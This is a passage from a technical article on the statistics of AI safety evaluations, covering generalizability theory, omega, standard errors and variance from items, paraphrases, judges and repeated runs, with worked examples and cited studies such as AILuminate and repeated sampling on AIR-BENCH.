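With 400 items, one paraphrase and one run, V(δ) in the example is 0.5 + 25 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 26.5, so G is 100 / 126.5, or 0.79. The three shifts add another 15.4, almost all from the single paraphrase, so Φ is 100 / 141.9, or 0.70.

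### How alpha and omega fit in

When a table has only one kind of repetition, such as runs or paraphrases, G for the average of its columns equals Cronbach's alpha, as Lee and Harris note. Omega differs slightly when the loadings are unequal. Generalizability theory treats the columns as a random sample from all those the tester might have used, so it counts differences in loading as an interaction and therefore as error, while omega treats the columns as fixed and counts those differences as signal. In the earlier example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, this accounts for the whole difference between a G of 0.740 and an omega of 0.745.

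The gap is much larger when the tester leaves out a source of error altogether. Suppose she gives the models in the example 400 items in one paraphrase and calculates alpha from the models-by-items table. Any two items vary together because of both V(m) and V(mw), since they share a style. Alpha is therefore 125 / (125 + 600/400), or 0.99, and omega is the same if the loadings are equal. Yet only 0.79 of the variance would carry over to other paraphrases. Lee and Harris point out more generally that the proof that alpha is a lower bound on reliability does not apply when the tester cares about a source of error that the data don't contain.

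Dependability (Φ) can also stay high when the unsafe rate shifts by an amount that matters. In the earlier benchmark with four paraphrases, the unsafe rate rose from 4% under the first to 13% under the last, while omega was 0.99. With items as the rows and unlimited runs, the four-paraphrase average has a G of 0.94 and a Φ of 0.93, because the items differ so much that the shift is a small share of the variance. The standard deviation between the paraphrases' unsafe rates, 3.9 points, is more useful here because a regulator can compare it directly with a 5% limit.

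### A ceiling that more items can't raise

As the number of items grows, every term in V(δ) shrinks towards zero except V(mw)/W. More runs shrink only the last term. With one paraphrase, G therefore approaches a ceiling:

highest possible G = V(m) / [V(m) + V(mw)] = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80

With two paraphrases the ceiling is 0.89, with four it is 0.94, and with ten it is 0.98. The tester can use the components to compare designs before paying for them:

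| Design | Responses per model | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 items, one paraphrase, one run | 400 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 400 items, one paraphrase, five runs | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 4,000 items, one paraphrase, one run | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 100 items, each in all four paraphrases | 400 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 400 items, 100 in each of four paraphrases | 400 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 400 items, 40 in each of ten paraphrases | 400 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

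In the last two designs, each item appears in only one style, but the styles are spread over the benchmark. These designs need no more responses than the first design and work better than sending every item in every style, because they keep all 400 items. The tester can't estimate the variance components from these designs alone, so a smaller pilot is needed in which every model gets every item in every paraphrase. The tester can then use the pilot's estimates to plan the full evaluation.

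As in the earlier example with 12 responses per item, single runs give the most reliable average for a fixed number of responses, provided new items and paraphrases cost nothing to write. Anand also found that a single run was best at every budget examined when dividing the budget between items, judges and runs. Repeated runs are still necessary in the pilot.

The ceiling applies when one wording effect runs through the whole benchmark, as happens when every request follows the same template or comes from writers with the same blunt style. If each item has its own unrelated wording, the model-by-wording effects average out over the items, as other item-specific effects do.

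Anand measured an equivalent ceiling for judges. The formula is the same, with the interaction between the system under test and the judge in place of V(mw). Nine judges scored the responses in that study, but the height of the ceiling depended heavily on which of them counted as acceptable. Three were there to test the method: a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge from a different provider. Leaving them out raised every ceiling:

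| Item set | Single-judge ceiling, all nine judges | Single-judge ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80, nine / six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's screened items | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 / 1 |

The judge counts assume 30 items and three runs. With six current judges, MT-Bench still needs five because its ceiling is 0.798, just below the target. A reliability figure for a judged benchmark therefore means little unless the tester names the judges she would have accepted.

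Anand also checked the assumption that averaging k judges divides their interaction variance by k. In random groups of two or three judges, the observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the prediction.

How judges give their verdicts can matter more than how many judges there are. When Anand had judges choose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. This part of the study had only 11 systems. Comparing responses in pairs also introduced a new bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. A tester would therefore have to show each pair in both orders.

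Reliability coefficients are also hard to estimate precisely, because V(m) has to be estimated from however many models the tester has. Anand therefore prefers the minimum detectable difference, 1.96 × √(2V(δ)), which doesn't involve V(m). Two scores have to differ by at least this much before the gap is unlikely to be chance. In the example, the minimum is 14.3 points with 400 items in one paraphrase and 5.5 points with 400 items spread over ten paraphrases. A tester comparing two frontier models with close scores would probably find this minimum more useful than either coefficient.

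### Consistent runs, less dependable scores

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates the method on simulated data, so its author, Kishore, knew the true variance components. The rows are 120 responses written by learners of English. Three language models grade each response from 0 to 5, five times with each of four versions of the grading instructions, for 7,200 grades in total.

Runs with the same judge and instructions agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. But when differences between judges and between instructions also count as error, a single grade has a generalizability of only 0.74 and a dependability of 0.67.

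The variance components explain the drop. Differences between responses have a variance of 1.089. The interactions of responses with judges, with instructions, and with both together have variances of 0.154, 0.052 and 0.072, and run-to-run noise has a variance of 0.108. A rerun repeats all three interactions, so they count as signal, and the reliability of one run is 1.367 / 1.475, or 0.93. If they count as error instead, the reliability is 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74. Omega from five runs of one judge and one set of instructions would be about 0.98, because it also counts the interactions as signal and measures the reliability of a five-run average.

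| Versions of instructions × judges × runs | Grades per response | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five runs of one configuration raise G only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four grades, from two judges each using two versions of the instructions, raise it to 0.88. Repeating runs would help much more if run-to-run noise were the largest component. The data are simulated, so they don't show which source is largest for real judges.

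The coefficients also depend on what the tester intends to claim. If she will only use these three judges, their disagreements about particular responses become part of what she is measuring. G for the 4 × 3 × 1 design then rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but it describes only the verdict of those three judges. Likewise, a developer who will always use one exact wording can treat it as fixed. In the earlier example, this raises the coefficient from 0.79 back to 0.99, provided the claim is limited to that wording.

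Kishore also biased the simulated judges toward longer responses. An extra standard deviation of length raised their average grade by 0.23 points relative to the human graders'. All the configurations shared the bias, so the analysis counted its effect as real differences between responses, which raised G, and the bias showed up only in the comparison with human grades.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, looked for such shared errors in real data. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. They used generalizability theory to split the variance in the squared differences between ratings and learning by source, including model and type of prompt. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of that variance. Much of the rest was common to all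 the models, and combining their ratings made the mismatch with learning worse. Averaging over more judges or paraphrases can reduce only the errors that differ between them.

### What the AILuminate figures measure

Messing used the same approach to obtain the AILuminate shares quoted earlier, such as 43.8% for the panel of three judges and less than 0.5% for the wording of the judge's instructions. Messing took one response from each of four models to each of 36 harmful requests, dropped three responses, and had the judges assess the remaining 141 repeatedly. The analysis contains no run-to-run or paraphrase variance from the tested models, because Messing never regenerated the responses or reworded the requests.

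This analysis treats each request and its response as one item, so the item variance includes the differences between the four models. The score under study is the average over all 141 responses, not any one model's unsafe rate. Messing notes that the analysis can't show whether a judge is harsher on one model than on another, which is the interaction that would change a ranking. The 43.8% for differences in strictness matters a great deal when a score is compared with a fixed limit, but it would cancel out when the same judges score all the models being compared.

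The percentages also depend on the size of the study. Judges' run-to-run noise was large for single responses, but averaging over 141 responses and many repeats reduced it to less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall score. The noise also differed by category. Its variance was 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes, so two verdicts on the same response would differ about 0.2% and 6.6% of the time, respectively.

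Messing used the components to compare 360 possible designs. Moving from one judge and one version of the instructions to three of each would nearly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. Using five versions, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A tester with a similar benchmark should therefore add judges before repeats.

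*CyclicJudge* (2026) includes the tested models' run-to-run noise as a separate component. On the 80 conversations of MT-Bench, this noise was lower for more capable models, and differences between the conversations were the largest source of variance in single scores. For the benchmark average, with one response per conversation and one judge, more than 94% of the variance came from differences in the judges' strictness. Averaging over 80 conversations shrinks the other components, but a single judge's strictness affects all 80 equally. Run-to-run noise was also low on MindEval, where each run is a ten-turn therapy session and the randomness averages out over the turns. None of the components covers variance from paraphrasing, so a safety tester would still have to run a pilot with reworded requests.

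### Yes/no scores

The analysis so far adds and subtracts percentage points, which works poorly when unsafe rates are close to zero. Suppose a paraphrase multiplies the odds of a harmful response by 2.7 for every model. A model with an unsafe rate of 1% rises to 2.7%, while one with a rate of 20% rises to 40%. In percentage points, the second model seems far more sensitive to the wording. The analysis counts this difference as V(mw), even though the paraphrase had the same effect on both models' odds and didn't change their order.

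A logistic mixed model avoids this by adding up effects on the logarithm of the odds:

log[p / (1 − p)] = μ + m + i + w + mi + mw + iw + miw

Here p is the probability of a harmful response in a cell. The formula has no error term e because the variance of a yes/no label, p(1 − p), depends only on p. The model is called "mixed" because it can treat some effects as fixed and others as random draws.

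The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a guide to such models for AI benchmarks, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The guide divides the variance in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 frontier AI models and three benchmarks, none of which measures safety.

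Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why the division is useful. The models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the argument questions, performance varied less from question to question, but the models were less consistent on each one. Adding questions would therefore make the table score more precise, while repeated runs would help the argument score more than the table score.

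The guide also separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions they represent. The first treats items as fixed and the second treats them as random, and the choice changes the confidence interval for a single model's score.

Logistic models also have drawbacks. If an AI model never gives a harmful response to an item, the data are compatible with any very low probability, so the estimate depends on the assumed distribution of effects. A reliability calculated from the log-odds ignores the noise in the labels, and the Stanford chapter calls it "idealized". The tester also has to convert the results back to percentages to describe a published unsafe rate.

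The choice of scale can also change how much wording appears to matter. Messing's analysis of MMLU, unlike the one of AILuminate, reworded the instructions to the tested models. Wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score in the linear analysis and 6.1% in the logistic one. Differences between questions were the largest source of variance in both.

### Few paraphrases, and which ones count

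Four paraphrases are too few to estimate a variance precisely, and collecting more responses under each doesn't help. In Kishore's simulation, the component for the average effect of the instructions was 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The component for the judges' average strictness, estimated from three judges, had an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The intervals for run-to-run noise and for the interactions with the 120 responses were much narrower, because the data contained far more examples of each.

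The interaction V(mw), which sets the ceiling, is harder to estimate when the rows are models. With ten models and four paraphrases, an estimate of 25 has a 95% interval from about 16 to 46, even with enough items to make the other errors negligible. Even if V(m) were known to be exactly 100, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.86. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases, which take little effort to write. Good models to test or use as judges are scarcer, so Kishore suggests reporting intervals or limiting the claim to the models in the study.

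The components also depend on which paraphrases the tester accepts as equivalent. In Messing's MMLU analysis, a fifth version of the instructions left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses reached the length limit before giving one. Messing excluded that version because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking the unfinished responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

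## Putting an error bar on one model's score

Many safety decisions compare a single model's score with a fixed limit. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), for example, the company could deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. The 2026 version calls for "appropriate safety margins" when xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable. The size of a sensible margin depends on the error in the score.

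Suppose a tester sends a model 100 randomly chosen requests, once each, and passes the model if fewer than five responses are harmful. A model with a true unsafe rate of 5% would pass 44% of the time, and one with a rate of 7% would pass 16% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the tester would have to see no more than one harmful response.

Omega can't provide a margin of error for one model's score. If the table's rows are models, omega is undefined because there are no other models to compare with. If the rows are the model's items, omega can be calculated, but it measures how reliably the scores distinguish those items from each other.

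### Borrowing the error from other models

If other models have taken the same test, the tester can convert their reliability into an error in points, called the standard error of measurement:

SEM = σₓ × √(1 − reliability)

Here σₓ is the standard deviation of the models' observed scores. In the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter's example, a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90 give an SEM of 1.58 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points on either side of a score. Unlike reliability, the SEM doesn't depend on how much the models in the panel differ. In the earlier example with an error of 2 points, reliability was 0.96 for a mixed leaderboard and 0.50 for close competitors, but the SEM is 2 points for both.

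The tester can reuse this figure for a new model if she keeps the same items, wording, judge, temperature and number of runs, and if the new model's scores are about as noisy as the panel's. The last condition often fails, because the noise in yes/no labels depends on the unsafe rate. If all the items are equally risky, an SEM from a panel of models with unsafe rates near 20% would be four times too large for a model at 1%. Using an SEM from very safe models for a borderline model is more dangerous, because it would make the model's score look far too precise.

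A panel's reliability also usually leaves out shifts that affect every model equally, but these matter when a score has to meet a limit. Including them raises the SEM from 5.1 to 6.5 points in the previous section's example of 400 items in one paraphrase.

### The error in one model's average

With repeated runs, the tester can calculate the error from the model's own data. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, treat each item as having its own probability of a given outcome, here a harmful response. These probabilities have a mean of μ and a variance of σ² across items. If the tester averages k runs of n randomly chosen items, the variance of the score is:

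Var(score) = σ²/n + v/(nk), where v = μ − μ² − σ²

The first term is the between-item part, which reflects which items she happened to choose. The second is the within-item part, which reflects run-to-run noise. Here v is the average of p(1 − p) over the items. Adding items shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second.

Suppose there are 100 items, the average unsafe rate is 5% and the between-item variance is 0.02. Then v is 0.05 − 0.0025 − 0.02 = 0.0275. With one run, the variance of the score is 0.0002 + 0.000275, so the standard error is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. If the tester only wants the model's rate on these 100 items, she drops the first term, because the choice of items is no longer a source of error.

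| Standard error of the unsafe rate | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| For new items of the same kind | 2.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |
| For these 100 items only | 1.7 points | 0.5 points | 0 |

The first row is the right one for a limit on restricted queries in general, because users will send queries that are not in the test. The second row is right for checking whether an update has changed a model's behaviour on a fixed test.

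The items-by-runs reliability from the same data is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0275), or 0.42, for one run, and the Spearman–Brown formula raises it to 0.88 for ten runs. Neither figure measures the error in points, because neither depends on the number of items. With 10,000 items of the same kind, the reliabilities would be unchanged, but the standard errors for new items would fall from 2.2 and 1.5 points to 0.22 and 0.15.

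Reliability can rise while the standard error grows. If the between-item variance were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the ten-run reliability would be 0.98, but the standard error for new items would be 2.0 points instead of 1.5. Larger differences between items raise omega because they count as signal, but they also add error when the score is generalised to new items.

To estimate the error for new items, the tester divides the variance of the item averages by n. For the fixed set, she averages the earlier estimate of each item's noise, k/(k − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂), and divides by nk. For new items, Zhang, Cai and Chen put the variance of the item averages into their formula as σ². Those averages contain some run-to-run noise, so the formula counts part of that noise twice. In the example, this gives an error of 1.6 points instead of 1.5 with ten runs, and 2.0 instead of 1.8 with two.

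### Pooled responses and shifts between runs

Treating ten runs of 100 items as 1,000 independent responses would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which is less than half the correct value for new items and about a third too large for the fixed set.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same mistake on a coding benchmark. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two prompts. For a typical model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard.

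Zhou and colleagues also calculated that unlimited runs would narrow a typical model's interval for new problems by only 14%, and by 23% at most, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. They used a temperature of 0.3, so both reductions would probably be larger at the default settings of most models. In the safety example, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 35%, because more of the variance comes from noise.

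Repeating old items can still be worthwhile if new ones are expensive to write and check. Their formula for the best number of runs per item is √(v/σ² × cost of an item / cost of a response). If a new item costs as much as 20 responses, the best number in the safety example is about five. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs to estimate v and σ² separately.

These formulas assume that responses are independent once the item is fixed, and some of the data in *Beyond the Singular* appear to violate this. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.6% on the 1,319 mathematics problems of GSM8K, but its best and worst runs out of 50 were 18.6 points apart. If responses were independent, the standard deviation of a run's score could be no more than 1 point, and 50 runs would typically span 4 points or less. Something must have shifted whole runs, perhaps a fault in extracting the answers. A tester should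 compare the standard deviation of her run scores with √(v/n), which is 1.7 points in the safety example. If the standard deviation is much larger, the interval needs another term for shifts between runs.

A model's average score can appear to stabilise over repeated runs while its error is still large. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tests SimpleAudit, a tool that scores a model's safety from 0 to 100. For safe models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The nine-run and ten-run averages have to be close because they share nine runs, so the small gap does not support the paper's conclusion that ten runs fix the score to within about one point. If the runs are independent and roughly normal, a gap of 8.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 11 points for one run and a standard error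 of about 3.5 points for the ten-run average. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so ten runs are too few to confirm a difference of 5 points, the smallest the paper aims to detect.

### Adding the effect of wording

All of these errors are for one wording of each request. If the tester uses W wordings and k runs of each, the variance becomes:

Var(score) = σ²/n + τ²/W + u²/(nW) + v/(nWk)

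The new term τ² is the variance of the model's unsafe rate across wording styles. The tester estimates it from a pilot like the one in the previous section. The smaller term u² covers effects of wording that differ from item to item. Only the last term contains k, so more runs can't reduce the uncertainty due to wording.

Suppose the unsafe rate in the example has a standard deviation of 2 points between wordings, so that τ² is 0.0004, and u² is zero:

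| Design with 100 items | Responses | Standard error for new items and wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 100 | 3.0 points |
| One wording, ten runs | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| One wording, 100 runs | 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| Ten wordings, one run of each | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Once ten runs have produced 1,000 responses with one wording, collecting another 9,000 with the same wording would barely reduce the error, but spreading the original 1,000 over ten wordings would cut it by about a third.

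Published error bars often leave out the variance caused by wording and other choices in the test's design. In a political annotation example and a safety example that reworded only the judge's instructions, Messing found that conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Messing also notes that OpenAI's system cards use intervals based on resampling only the attempts at each problem, which OpenAI itself warns "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

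Collecting more items under one configuration can make the error bar more misleading. Messing had three language models, each given five versions of the prompt, judge matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two responses. In a simulation of 2,000 matches based on these scores, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Adding matches had narrowed the interval around a value specific to that judge and prompt.

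### Repeated sampling on AIR-BENCH

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how often a model fails on repeated requests. Broadwater took five requests from each of 18 categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on risk categories in government regulations and company policies. Broadwater sent these 90 requests to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. A conventional evaluation used three responses to each request at temperature zero, while the repeated test used 100 at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini judged every response.

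Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly equal scores in the conventional evaluation, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the repeated test at temperature zero, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. The gap between them depends heavily on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
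| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Most of Gemma's failures were therefore hedged or partial answers, while most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. GPT-OSS also failed less often at higher temperatures, about 3% of the time at 0.8. This may be because always choosing the most likely word can get a model stuck repeating itself.

Averaging three responses gives the right failure rate on average, though less precisely than averaging 100. Broadwater nonetheless concludes that shallow testing hides large differences in reliability. Under the published scoring rules, the labels from the repeated test imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. With 270 responses per model, chance could move these scores by a few hundredths at most, which is too little to reach the shallow test's 0.978 and 0.989. The two evaluations must therefore differ in something besides the number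 of runs, such as how they were scored.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), gives similar evidence. With only three responses per request, one of the four models failed 31.9% of the time, and the others failed between about 7% and 11% of the time. The paper also reports that repeated sampling changes the order of the models, but the figures for Gemma and GPT-OSS don't show such a change, because GPT-OSS is ahead on both measures.

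Extra runs reveal which requests fail only occasionally. Some requests produced both refusals and compliance under identical settings, and fewer requests had no failures after 100 responses than after three. This count inevitably falls because every extra response is another chance to fail, but the average failure rate does not tend to rise with more responses.

The test also has far more responses (9,000) than requests (90). Broadwater finds that estimates settle after 20 to 50 responses per request, but this applies only to the fixed set of requests. For new requests, Gemma's 19.5% score could have a standard error of up to 4.2 points if its failures are concentrated on a few of the 90 requests, compared with 0.4 points if all the responses are treated as independent.

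Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by the number of queries to predict about 19,500 failures for Gemma in 100,000 queries. This prediction applies only if all 100,000 queries resemble the test requests. If only one in 1,000 does, the prediction falls to about 20.

### Rare failures

A reliability coefficient is especially unhelpful when failures are rare. If a model gives no harmful responses in 100 items, its omega is undefined, and the usual standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly suggests that the score is perfectly precise. But the tester can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. A model with a failure rate of 3% would produce 100 harmless responses in a row about 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. With 300 different items and no failures, the limit falls to about 1%.

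Repeating the same 100 items ten times doesn't lower the limit for new items by the same amount. If the model always fails on 2% of possible requests and never on the rest, a sample of 100 items has a 13% chance of including none of the requests it fails on, and rerunning that sample would never reveal them.

The average failure probability isn't sufficient either if users can try again. Three models could all have an average unsafe rate of 5% and respond very differently to persistence:

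| How harmful responses are spread over items | Reliability of one run | Share of items with a harmful response within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every item has a 5% chance | 0 | 40% |
| Between-item variance of 0.02, as in the example | 0.42 | 16% |
| 5% of items always fail, the rest never | 1 | 5% |

The middle row assumes that the items' probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common choice for values between 0 and 1. All three models are equally likely to give a harmful response on the first attempt, but repeated attempts are least likely to get one from the model with the highest reliability. A tester concerned about repeated attempts should report the chance of at least one harmful response in a stated number of tries, along with the average rate.

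### What to report

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests printing the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. A safety score needs somewhat more, because readers also need to know which changes the error covers. For the running example with ten runs of one wording, a full report would contain:

| Report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Design | 100 items and their source, one wording, ten runs, one judgment per response |
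| Settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature, dates, judge model, judge's instructions, definition of a harmful response |
| Score | Unsafe rate of 5.0%, with the rate in each run |
| Variance components | 0.02 between items, 0.0275 between runs of an item, 0.0004 between wordings (from a pilot) |
| 95% intervals | ±1.0 points for these items and this wording, ±3.0 for new items, ±4.9 for new items and wordings |
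| Omega | 0.88 for the ten-run total, with this model's items as rows and runs as columns; 0.42 for a single run |

The widest interval nearly reaches zero, where a symmetric interval is a poor approximation and a logistic model would be better.

The report should also state how many configurations the tester tried before choosing the published one. Messing calculates the expected advantage of picking the best of several configurations as the standard deviation of their scores times a factor that grows with the number tried. For five wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the factor is 1.16 and the advantage is 2.3 points. A developer whose model has an average unsafe rate of 6% could therefore expect the best of five such wordings to give a rate of 3.7%, which is below a 5% limit.
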